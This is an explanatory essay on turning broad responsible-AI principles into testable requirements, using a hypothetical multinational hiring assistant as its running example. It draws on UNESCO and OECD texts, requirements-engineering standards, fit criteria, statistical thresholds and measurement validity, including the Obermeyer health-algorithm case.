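# Turning broad responsibility requirements for AI systems into testable criteria

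## What responsible AI means and whom it protects

Responsible AI is the effort to design, build, use and govern artificial intelligence so that it respects human rights, protects people from harm and serves the public. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, use a similar definition to compare countries. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found that they often mention "responsible AI" but rarely define responsibility.

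The vagueness matters once somebody has to check compliance. A general duty, such as "respect local customs", becomes a requirement when a legislator, a standards body or a company imposes it on a particular AI system or the organisation behind it. The people who must comply then need to know who owes what to whom, and what evidence would show that they have complied.

### Models, systems and a hiring assistant

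An AI model is the part of the software that has learned from data. It is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a training process has adjusted until the outputs fit the examples. A language model has learned from text and writes by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People use it to answer questions or hold a conversation. An AI system consists of one or more models and the parts around them, including the data that go in, the screens people see and the rules for what happens to the output. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, defines an AI system by its function, which is to infer from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence its surroundings.

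Suppose a logistics company recruits in Germany, Kenya and Indonesia and buys an AI hiring assistant from a software vendor. The EU's AI Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the company the "deployer". The assistant ranks the applicants for each vacancy with a model trained on past hiring decisions, and answers applicants' questions by chat with a language model. Recruiters see the ranking and choose whom to interview. If busy recruiters open only the top twenty files, a small error in the ranking can determine whose application is read. Examining the ranking model alone would not reveal this, which is why duties usually apply to the whole system.

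### Duties of people, qualities of a system

"Responsible" can describe the people behind the assistant or the assistant itself. When it describes people, it means that the vendor and the employer have duties and must answer for them. The vendor should test the ranking before selling it, and the employer should name somebody who can reverse a wrong rejection. Software cannot have duties, so calling the assistant "responsible" is shorthand for saying that it behaves as people who took their duties seriously would want it to, for example by giving true and courteous answers and not penalising women in its rankings.

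The international texts assign responsibility to people and organisations. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the member states of the UN's education, science and culture agency adopted in November 2021, says that ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons, meaning human beings, companies and public bodies. It also says that states should not give AI systems legal personality. The OECD's phrase "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" describes the stewards as responsible and the AI as trustworthy. The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed were less consistent. They variously named developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry as the accountable party, and they differed on whether an AI itself should ever be held accountable in a human-like way.

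Both readings appear in Australia's eight AI ethics principles, which Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, sort into two sets. Wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety resemble qualities that engineers already design into software and check. Transparency, contestability (a way for people to challenge an outcome) and accountability are matters of governance. The sorting is rough, since explaining a decision takes both software and a willing employer, but it affects how to test each principle. A tester can check whether the assistant ranks fairly by running it on a batch of applications and inspecting the results. Checking whether a rejected applicant can contest the decision requires reading the complaints procedure and preferably filing a complaint. The assistant could pass every check on its output even if nobody reads the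 complaints, and a conscientious employer with perfect records could still be using a ranking that treats applicants badly.

### Four groups of duties

UNESCO's stated aim is to make AI work for the good of humanity, individuals, societies and the environment. Australia's first principle, as Zhu and colleagues give it, covers individuals, society and the environment. Cultural customs form a fourth group, but their place in the documents is much less settled.

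Duties to people concern identifiable individuals. UNESCO, for instance, says people should know when an AI system has informed a decision about them, and should have access to the reasons if the decision affects their rights. For the hiring assistant, the broad duty is to treat every applicant fairly.

Duties to society cover damage spread so widely that perhaps no single person could prove an injury. UNESCO asks states to ensure that mass adoption of AI does not widen the gap between rich and poor, or between people with good access to technology and those without. The assistant's broad duty is to avoid deepening inequality in the labour market. If the chat works well only on a recent phone with a fast connection, some rural Kenyans will give up halfway through, and the company will never see their applications.

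The assistant's broad duty is to respect the customs of applicants in each country. Because communities share customs, this duty goes beyond fairness to individual applicants. For example, the assistant should address people in the locally polite form and should not offer a Muslim applicant in Jakarta an interview during Friday prayers. UNESCO says that states should take local customs and religious traditions into full consideration, but that human rights take precedence. So if managers in one office have always given a certain job to men, the assistant must not treat that as a custom to respect.

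Under the UNESCO text, everyone involved with an AI system should reduce its environmental impact, including its carbon footprint. For the hiring assistant, the broad requirement is to keep the environmental impact of running it low. When an applicant asks for the closing date, a database lookup can supply it, so the company would have to justify running a large language model instead.

One fault can breach several of these duties. If the chat handles Swahili badly, an applicant in Mombasa gets wrong information about her application. Over a few thousand applications, Swahili speakers as a group lose access to jobs, and the company has also slighted the language they would normally use for such a conversation.

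### The documents behind the duties

None of the main international texts is binding law. The OECD issued five principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2023 and 2024: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which sets out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In July 2020, the group followed these with a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves. UNESCO's text, which states apply voluntarily, is the longest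 and covers eleven areas of policy action.

Jobin and colleagues searched for AI guidelines until April 2019 and grouped the principles in the 84 documents they found under eleven headings. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, beneficence (doing good) in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. No principle appeared in all of them, and documents often used the same word with different meanings.

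| Source | Cultural customs | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | A policy area for culture, mainly heritage, languages and cultural markets; local customs and religious traditions in a paragraph on governance | A policy area of its own, covering carbon, energy and raw materials |
| OECD | "Diversity" in a list of values; no mention of customs | A goal under the first principle; absent from the list of risks to manage |
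| European Commission | No separate requirement; diversity sits with non-discrimination and accessibility | Part of the sixth requirement, which extends to future generations and other living beings |
| Jobin and colleagues | No separate principle; diversity and plurality count under justice and fairness | Sustainability, in 14 of 84 documents |

In 2024 the OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability to its 2019 AI principles, saying the subject had grown in importance. But environmental damage is not among the principles' examples of risks that AI actors should manage (harmful bias, human rights, safety, security, privacy, labour and intellectual property). An employer could read the principles closely and conclude only that it should benefit the environment where possible. UNESCO demands far more. It asks companies as well as states to assess a system's direct and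 indirect environmental impact over its whole life, including the extraction of raw materials for the hardware. It also asks AI actors to favour methods that use data and energy efficiently, and to avoid using AI where the environmental harm would be disproportionate.

Customs are covered less well, even by UNESCO. Its policy area for culture deals with museums, endangered languages, training for artists and the visibility of local content in recommendations. In the provision most relevant to the hiring assistant, UNESCO asks states to examine how translation tools and voice assistants affect the nuances of human language. These provisions are useful, but they protect culture as heritage and as an industry. A vendor who wants to know how a chat assistant should address a sixty-year-old applicant in Surabaya will find only the general instruction to consider local customs.

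This may be partly because of who wrote the early guidelines. Twenty of the 84 documents came from the United States and fourteen from the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Jobin and colleagues warned that the debate risked neglecting local knowledge and cultural pluralism, and UNESCO's member states used almost the same words in their preamble two years later. Jobin and colleagues also acknowledged that their search probably favoured documents in English, which may have exaggerated the imbalance.

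### Trustworthy, safe, lawful, aligned

Writers on AI often use these words as if they meant "responsible". The meanings overlap, but each word can apply to a system when "responsible" doesn't, or the reverse. If a requirement confuses them, testers will look for the wrong evidence.

A trustworthy system deserves reliance. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this from trust, which is a person's estimate of how the system will behave and can be too high or too low. Suppose the vendor has built a ranking that is accurate for German warehouse jobs and has documented its limits. The ranking is trustworthy for that use. If the employer then uses it for office jobs in Nairobi without a trial, the employer has acted irresponsibly, even though the product is the same.

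Engineers ordinarily use "safety" to mean that a system works as intended and does not expose people to unreasonable danger. An assistant that never breaks down, resists every attempt to steal applicants' data and gives no dangerous advice is safe in that sense, but it may still mark down everyone who has taken parental leave. UNESCO equates safety risks with unwanted harms in general, which include unfair rejections. But a definition that broad covers most of responsibility, so engineers can't use it to decide what to look for.

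Zhu and colleagues describe law as the minimum standard of behaviour and ethics as the maximum. If one of the three countries had no rule against asking applicants whether they plan to have children, an assistant that asked would be lawful there but would still treat women unfairly. Well-intentioned measures can also break the law. To check the ranking for bias, the employer may want to record each applicant's religion or ethnic origin, which a privacy statute may forbid. Jobin and colleagues noted a similar conflict within the guidelines, between using larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias and giving individuals control over their own data.

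An aligned system pursues what the people who direct it actually want. This is hard to achieve because nobody can specify every goal, side effect and constraint in advance, and a system optimises only what someone has specified. If the assistant is told to find applicants who resemble past successful hires, it may learn to pass over older people because earlier recruiters did, even though the employer only wanted good workers. Fixing this would align the assistant with the employer, which would be a large improvement if the employer is decent. But an assistant could also be perfectly aligned with an employer who wanted to keep out likely union members, and it would then undermine the labour rights on the OECD's list of values. Some writers use "alignment" to mean alignment with human values at large, which is close to responsible behaviour, but then somebody has to decide whose values count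 in a system that serves three countries.

### Metrics, benchmarks, impact assessments and audits

People who check requirements mostly use four tools. A metric is a rule that turns observations into a number, such as the share of women among the twenty applicants the assistant ranks highest. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as 500 applicant questions with approved answers, that a buyer can use to compare rival assistants. An impact assessment is a structured written inquiry, usually done before the assistant is used, into whom it may affect, how badly, and how likely this is. In an audit, an examiner from inside or outside the company checks the assistant, or the company's conduct, against stated criteria.

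Computing researchers have produced many metrics, but most of them cover only a few of the duties. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 articles and sorted them by the eleven principles of Jobin and colleagues. Fairness accounts for 46% of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together account for about 90%. The other seven principles, including sustainability, dignity and solidarity, share the rest.

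The principles that guidelines mention most are not always the ones researchers measure most. Trust has 84 measures but appears in only 28 of the 84 guidelines, while responsibility and non-maleficence appear in 60 guidelines each and are both among the neglected seven. Convenience probably explains more. Researchers can ask users in a questionnaire how much they trust a system, and Rismani and colleagues observe that precedent and available tools often determine what gets measured. Their search covered only computing research, so methods from law, anthropology or environmental science could fill some of the gaps.

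UNESCO asks for international standards with "measurable, testable levels" of safety and transparency, so that assessors can judge systems objectively. It makes no similar request in its chapters on culture and the environment.

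## What makes a requirement testable

Engineers tried to write testable requirements long before anyone wrote principles for AI. Their current international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. It also lists nine characteristics of a good requirement, including that it is unambiguous, meaning that it allows only one reading, and that it is verifiable. *ImReq* (2026), a paper on software for checking requirements, summarises "verifiable" as meaning that somebody must be able to confirm the requirement by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test.

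An examiner could apply all four methods to the hiring assistant by inspecting the employer's complaints procedure, analysing the vendor's electricity records, asking for a demonstration that applicants can reach a human, and testing the ranking on a batch of applications. A requirement can therefore be verifiable without containing a number, although numbers help. *UOOR* (2025), which proposes a new way of writing requirements, criticises the standard for offering little guidance beyond the remark that "verifiability is enhanced when the requirement is measurable".

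*Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) draws a list of warning signs from the standard, including subjective language, ambiguous adverbs and adjectives, superlatives such as "highest", and open-ended, unverifiable terms. An older IEEE standard gave "works well" and "good human interface" as examples of unverifiable requirements. In *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard*, Meyer (2011) thought that advice worth repeating in every software engineering course. The requirement "The hiring assistant shall treat applicants with respect" is unverifiable too.

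A verifiable requirement can still be wrong. The 29148 standard has a separate term, requirements validation, for confirming that the requirements describe the system the stakeholders intended.

### Fit criteria

Adding a fit criterion can make a vague requirement testable. *Atomic Requirements* (Robertson and Robertson, 2009) defines a fit criterion as a measurement that lets a tester judge objectively whether a solution fits the requirement. O'Reilly's *Fit Criteria and Rationale*, a chapter from a requirements textbook, gives the example of a rope. A tester can't check whether the rope is "of a suitable size", but can measure whether it is 2 centimetres in diameter and 2 metres long.

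In the Robertsons' library example, the chief librarian wants the software to identify a borrower's outstanding loans, so that staff can see what is overdue before they extend a loan. The fit criterion defines outstanding loans as those with an expiry date of today or earlier. This settles whether a book due back today counts, which the original sentence left open. Hardly anyone will object to that decision, but when a requirement uses a word like "respect", people may agree on the sentence and still disagree about every such decision.

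Fit criteria often contain percentages, and *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) objects that some of these cover an unlimited number of cases, while testing can show success only in particular ones. Meyer makes a similar objection to the IEEE standard's model requirement that a program produce its output within 20 seconds 60% of the time and always within 30 seconds. Nobody can run every case, and the 60% means nothing without assumptions about how likely the different cases are. For the hiring assistant, the main assumption is that the test conversations resemble those that applicants will have later.

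### Qualities met to a degree

Requirements engineers long treated qualities such as usability and flexibility differently from functions. From the early 1990s, some called these qualities "softgoals", meaning goals with no clear-cut criterion for success. Analysts considered a softgoal "satisficed", or met well enough, when they had sufficient evidence for it and little against it. If the evidence was weak or conflicting, stakeholders had to decide.

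In an office system, for example, analysts might break flexibility down into flexible work patterns and room for growth. Letting staff open each other's files would help with flexible work patterns but make the system less secure. Similarly, an assistant can be more or less respectful, and a change that makes it more respectful, such as answering every question at length, may make it slower.

Whether a requirement is soft depends partly on its wording. "Prevent any unauthorised access to customer data" describes a quality, while "Grant access only to users who log in with an authorised name and password" describes a function that a tester can check quickly. But if a thief logs in with a stolen password, the system violates the first requirement and still meets the second. Making a requirement testable often narrows it in this way, so someone has to decide whether what was left out matters.

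### From values to observables

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) sets out a method for making these decisions about AI. The group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann foundation, uses four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general ethical concern, such as transparency. Criteria define what fulfils or violates the value. People usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they need indicators, which are signs that it does. Observables record how far each indicator holds.

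For transparency, one of the group's criteria is that the developer discloses where its datasets came from. An indicator is whether anyone has documented the data's origin, and the observables range from comprehensive logging with version control to no logging. The group uses "criterion" differently from the engineers. Its criterion is an aspect of transparency that a developer can't pass or fail until someone picks the lowest acceptable observable.

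The group stresses that nobody can deduce a lower level from the one above it. People have to argue for each step, and each involves a value judgement. The group gives the example of a lake whose users all want good water quality. People who drink from it want a low phosphate level, while those who fish in it want more phosphate because it feeds the fish. They could agree on how to measure phosphate and still disagree about which readings are good.

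The group then combines the observables into a grade for each value, from A to G, modelled on the energy label for appliances. It recommends minimum requirements, so that one bad result lowers the whole grade, over averaging, which it considered and which would let a good result make up for a bad one. It reasons that every indicator is necessary, because checking a system for bias and then ignoring the findings has the same effect as never checking. The group admits that minimum requirements give a vendor little reason to improve any single indicator beyond the minimum.

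The group leaves it to regulators and users, rather than the label, to decide whether a system is acceptable. They should demand higher grades where a system could do more harm and where people depend more on its decisions. VDE later turned the method into a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, which covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. It drops environmental sustainability, one of the six values on the 2020 label.

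### Respect, step by step

Suppose the vendor and the employer use this method on "the hiring assistant shall treat applicants with respect". They start by defining respect. It could mean how applicants feel, which can be measured with questionnaires. Rismani and colleagues list scales on which people report whether a system made them feel less than fully human. The two companies instead define respect as how the assistant behaves. This is a value choice, because an applicant's humiliation at a correctly worded message no longer counts as evidence of disrespect. They also restrict the requirement to the chat. That choice matters even more, since the ranking can now exclude people for absurd reasons without violating the requirement.

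Next they choose criteria, as the group defines the term. They include courtesy and taking applicants' questions seriously, but leave out candour. Some applicants with no chance of getting the job would find a frank answer more respectful than a warm one. Leaving out candour favours applicants who would rather not be told they have no chance, as well as an employer who wants to avoid telling them.

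They choose two indicators of courtesy: the assistant uses a polite form of address in the applicant's language, and it makes no demeaning remarks. The indicator of seriousness is that the assistant answers every direct question or passes it to a recruiter. All three seem necessary for respect, but they aren't sufficient. An assistant could meet them all and still ask somebody for the same document four times, because they also chose not to include an indicator for repeated requests.

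To get observables, the companies run a trial in each country and draw 200 conversations at random. Two raters read each conversation and answer yes or no for each indicator. Choosing the raters is a value choice about whose judgement counts. The companies hire local people who have recently looked for work because they think these people know better than recruiters what applicants find insulting, although recruiters would be the cheapest raters.

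Even with written instructions, the raters will sometimes disagree. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), two researchers screened papers for a review using ten written criteria. Their initial agreement on the full texts was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The companies decide that a conversation fails if either rater answers no on any indicator, which resolves doubts in the applicant's favour. But this rule also gives a wrong pronoun the same weight as an insult, which many applicants might dispute.

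Finally, they need a threshold, and they choose 5%. The assistant passes in a country if no more than 5% of its conversations there fail, and it must pass in all three countries. If 30,000 people use the chat each year, the companies have decided to accept up to 1,500 disrespectful conversations a year.

The assistant can now pass or fail. But other people could have started from the same sentence, made different choices and written a rule that this assistant fails, so the companies should publish their choices along with the result.

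### Checking the organisation, or cutting the requirement

*capAI*, a March 2022 procedure for assessing systems under the draft EU AI Act, focuses on how an organisation works. Reviewers go through each stage of a system's life, from design, development and evaluation to operation and retirement. They produce an internal review protocol, a summary datasheet for the EU's planned public database and an optional public scorecard. The draft Act already classed recruitment as high-risk, so the hiring assistant's vendor could have used the procedure. Because capAI was written for the draft, following it does not establish compliance with the final law.

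*capAI* assumes that a standardised, auditable process prevents the most common failures. But the process checks whether an organisation adheres to values it has defined itself. If the vendor had defined respect as replying within a minute, reviewers could find no fault with its process. The AI Ethics Impact Group warned in 2020 that a pure process approach invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, and moves sensitive decisions into internal committees. *capAI* requires organisations to state their trade-offs explicitly, but it keeps the full protocol confidential, so applicants would see at most the scorecard.

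*Verifiable RAI Requirement*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, says that every responsible-AI requirement should have specific acceptance criteria that a person or a machine can check later. If nobody can tell whether the system meets a requirement, the development team should revise the requirement or remove it from the specification. CSIRO acknowledges that some principles, such as human-centred values, are hard to validate with numbers.

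There is a good argument for removing a requirement that nobody can check, because it makes a specification look more demanding than it is and developers will sensibly ignore it. But the requirements that are hardest to check include respect, dignity and regard for local customs, so a team that removed every such requirement would be left with the duties that were already easy to measure. The advice also allows the team to revise a requirement instead. For example, a team that can't test whether the assistant is respectful can require the employer to read complaints about disrespect and act on them. The AI Ethics Impact Group recommends combining requirements on the system with requirements on the process for much the same reason.

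### What a pass proves

The 5% rule is a criterion about the system's behaviour. Criteria can also concern outcomes for people, the process an organisation follows, or its documents.

| Subject of the criterion | Example for the hiring assistant | What a pass proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | In a survey, no more than 5% of applicants report humiliating treatment | Few of the people who replied felt humiliated in that period | How the others felt, and whether the assistant was the cause |
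| System behaviour | No more than 5% of conversations fail the raters' check | This version behaves acceptably in conversations like those in the test | Whether applicants suffer harm that the raters can't see |
| Process | A recruiter reviews every complaint within ten days | Staff carried out the step | Whether the review changed anything |
| Documents | The vendor's file describes its tests of the chat | The description exists | Whether it is accurate and the tests were any good |

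Outcomes are closest to what the duty is about, but the evidence comes late, when the assistant may already have insulted people. Behaviour can be tested before release. Process criteria are useful when people disagree about what a good result would be. Most of the AI Ethics Impact Group's indicators for justice are process criteria. They concern whether somebody reviewed the training data, examined the system's goals or provided a way to complain, so a vendor could get a good grade for justice largely by holding reviews.

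Computers can check some criteria automatically. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how organisations build responsible AI into their production systems. In some of the designs, engineers translate legal and ethical requirements into machine-readable rules, and the release software blocks an update if the model misses a threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origins. These rules enforce a threshold consistently, but people still have to decide what it should be. Many of the studies propose an architecture or a prototype, and fewer evaluate one in realistic use.

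### Measures without criteria

Most published measures come without such a rule. Besides sorting their 791 measures by principle, Rismani and colleagues examined how each one relates to harm, using a chain of concepts from safety engineering. A measure quantifies an attribute, which is an observable property of part of a system. A criterion sets the acceptable range for that attribute. When the attribute leaves that range, the result is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. Harm is the effect that somebody experiences.

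In the hiring assistant, the chat's courtesy is an attribute, measured by the share of conversations that fail the raters' check. A share above 5% is a hazard. Harm occurs when an applicant feels degraded or abandons her application. Without the 5% threshold, nobody could tell from the measure whether there was a hazard.

Only 213 of the 791 measures, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Most of the criteria concerned fairness and called for equality between groups, which real systems rarely achieve. Some transparency criteria were almost as vague as "works well", such as one that good explanations should be stable, without specifying how stable.

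The survey also found no case in which researchers had measured one component of a system and empirically traced the result to a harm that users suffered. The measures may still be useful, but nobody has checked whether they detect what they are meant to detect, which is partly a question of construct validity. The missing link to harm is unsurprising, given that 57% of the measures concerned the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while only a quarter concerned people's interaction with the output.

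The gaps in available measures are widest for duties to society and to cultures. Rismani and colleagues assigned 205 measures to harms at the level of whole social systems. All of these concerned poor information or the environment, and none concerned cultural, socio-economic or political harm. The measures of dignity and solidarity all assessed how people interact with a system's output. About 17% of all measures in the collection relied on people's own perceptions, and the researchers found it hard to tell what hazard or harm these measures indicated.

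Four researchers selected the survey's papers, but the lead author did most of the later coding, and the team acknowledges that others might have categorised some measures differently. The survey appeared in October 2025, but its database search covered papers only up to August 2023, and the team stopped adding studies in February 2024. It therefore misses most of the measures that researchers have developed for recent chat assistants and AI agents.

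### Where thresholds come from

Some thresholds come from law, though legislators often leave others to set the numbers. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires thresholds but gives no figures, and a European standard on bias is still in draft.

Some thresholds come from convention. Rismani and colleagues mention the four-fifths rule, under which a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Using a familiar threshold reduces argument over the number and makes systems comparable, but familiarity doesn't show that the threshold suits a particular case.

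A human baseline is easier to defend. The employer could mix messages from its recruiters with messages from the assistant and have the raters judge them without knowing which is which. If 8% of the recruiters' conversations failed, a 5% threshold would be an improvement for applicants, but if only 2% failed, it would let the company replace its recruiters with a ruder assistant. A human baseline also carries over human faults, so a company with rude recruiters would get an easy target.

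The AI Ethics Impact Group prefers that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate the minimum levels. For the hiring assistant, rejected applicants ought to take part, but they are hard to find and have little reason to help. Current employees are easy to find and have all been through the hiring process, but because they were hired, their views may differ from those of rejected applicants.

Whatever its source, a threshold should also depend on how the system is used. The group gives the example of the same recommendation algorithm being used to select clothing advertisements, select job advertisements or determine access to medicines, with more at stake each time. A single rude reply from the hiring assistant might matter far more to someone in a town with one large employer than to someone with several offers.

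### Who has to prove it

A 5% threshold is not enough to decide whether an assistant passes, because the raters see only 200 conversations and the requirement covers all the assistant's conversations. If eight of the 200 fail, the observed failure rate is 4%, but an assistant with a true failure rate of 6% could easily do as well by chance.

The answer depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the vendor has to show that the true failure rate is below 5%, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing an assistant exactly at the threshold, no more than four of the 200 conversations may fail. If a complainant has to show that the true rate is above 5%, with the same risk of error, at least 16 must fail. Between five and 15 failures are too few to prove the complainant's case and too many to prove the vendor's, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

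It seems fair to put the burden on the vendor, which holds the records and can run more trials, whereas an applicant sees only her own conversation. But then an assistant that fails in only 2% of conversations, well within the tolerance, would still fail the test in a given country 37% of the time, and would pass in all three countries only about one time in four. The vendor can improve those odds by testing more conversations.

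Comparing groups requires still more data. Suppose that the assistant recommends about half of all applicants for interview, and the company will tolerate a difference of up to 5 percentage points between women and men. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.05, or 5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 10 points. Even if the observed rates are identical, the true rate for women could plausibly be almost 10 points lower than the rate for men, so the company cannot show that the difference is within its 5-point limit.

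A one-sided test is less demanding because it checks only whether women are at a disadvantage of 5 points or more. With the usual 5% risk of error, 1.645 standard errors must fit within the 5 points, which takes about 540 people in each group if the observed difference is exactly zero. But even if the system is perfectly equal, women will come out slightly behind by chance in about half of all tests, and with 540 per group the company would then fail. For an 80% chance of passing, it would need about 1,240 women and 1,240 men.

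Many groups will never be that large. If 60 blind people apply in a year, and the company compares them with 60 other applicants, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups is about 18 percentage points either way. The company could pool several years of data, submit invented applications that differ only in mentioning blindness, or have a recruiter read all 60 applications.

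## Whether a test measures the duty it is named after

Larger samples reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if a test measures the wrong thing. Qualities such as respect, fairness and need are constructs, which testers can only infer from indicators. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is named after. Reliability is how consistently the test gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A test can be very reliable and still have little validity, as was the case with an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients.

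### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, they use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, drawing on the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th case by case.

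The developers wanted to predict need, but they trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year. Costs were a convenient proxy because insurers record them and sick people usually cost more. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An examiner who compared the predictions only with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

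Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients' care. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, transport problems, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap in costs, a score that predicted costs accurately underestimated how ill Black patients were.

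To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a ranking without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No real proxy did as well. The researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, and Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the algorithm predicted total costs, compared with 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Chronic conditions are also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose them before they appear in the records.

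Human review corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on an index that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

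The hiring assistant's ranking may have the same weakness, since past hiring decisions are only a proxy for who would do the job well.

### Four levels, from an idea to a number

The developers of the health-care algorithm went straight from a broad idea to the data they had. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI researchers often do this, and they adapt a framework from the social sciences to prevent it. The framework has four levels:

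- The background concept is everything that people mean by a term.
- The systematised concept is an explicit definition, including which observable things count as evidence and how to combine them.
- The measurement instrument is the procedure for collecting the evidence, such as instructions for raters and a scoring rule.
- The measurements are the numbers that result.

The vendor and the employer included "the assistant makes no demeaning remarks" among their indicators of respect, but they didn't define "demeaning". The background concept of demeaning language toward applicants includes insults, but it may also include pity, condescension, jokes about an accent or the uninvited use of a first name. People in Germany, Kenya and Indonesia would probably list different examples.

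To systematise the concept, the companies have to choose from these lists. Wallach and colleagues work through a similar case, text that demeans social groups. They choose particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and use research on language and psychology to identify patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The companies could add a pattern that matters in recruitment, such as suggesting that someone can't do a job because of their group, and define the amount of demeaning language in a conversation as the number of times these patterns occur.

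The instrument consists of guidelines with examples and counterexamples, trained raters, and a rule for adding up their counts. The raters then read a sample of conversations and produce the measurements, perhaps zero for one and two for the next.

Suppose the companies skip the definition and ask raters whether each conversation is demeaning. In one conversation, the assistant tells a 58-year-old applicant that warehouse work "may be hard at your age". One rater says this is demeaning because it assumes that older people are frail, while another says it isn't because she considers it a helpful warning. They disagree about what "demeaning" means, but in the results this looks like an ordinary rating error, and the companies might respond by training the raters more thoroughly. Writing a definition would have required the companies to decide whether a well-meant generalisation counts as demeaning.

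Wallach and colleagues find this problem in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes in language models. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, and a model's score doesn't show how they decided.

A separate definition also lets more people take part. An applicant with a disability could tell the companies that she finds it demeaning when people call her "inspirational", but would find it much harder to object to a scoring script. Wallach and colleagues concede that getting AI researchers to work this way will take a lot of effort.

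### Kinds of validity

Testers have no record of the true amount of respect to compare a respect score with, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) describe seven kinds of validity and stress that each is a matter of degree. Face validity means that the results look plausible, and hypothesis validity means that they support what researchers already believe about the quality being measured. The other five are easiest to understand through tests that lacked them.

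**Content validity** is the extent to which a test covers every relevant part of a construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition includes people who were wrongly arrested and excludes people who committed crimes without being caught. Similarly, a test of demeaning language that checked only for insults would miss demeaning expressions of pity.

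**Convergent validity** means that a test's results agree with other validated measures of the same construct. Many US school districts score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. One teacher, Sarah Wysocki, received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is sound. COMPAS, for example, would probably agree with other tools that use arrests, because they share its fault.

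**Discriminant validity** requires that a test's results not track some other construct more closely than they should. The health-care scores depended partly on access to care, and therefore on race. Given Black Americans' health, Black patients should have been overrepresented among those with the greatest needs, but the scores indicated the opposite. A measure of demeaning language might fail by responding to any bad news, which the companies could check by testing whether it flags polite rejections.

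**Predictive validity** is how well a test's results predict related things that the test did not use. The health-care algorithm did not use health status as an input, so the researchers could use it to check the scores. They found that health differed by race among patients with the same score. The hiring companies could check whether applicants whose conversations fail the test are more likely to complain or withdraw.

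**Consequential validity** concerns what happens when people use a test's results. When school districts tied jobs and resources to teacher scores, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. One widely used scoring system also gave consistently lower scores to teachers in schools with more poor and non-white pupils.

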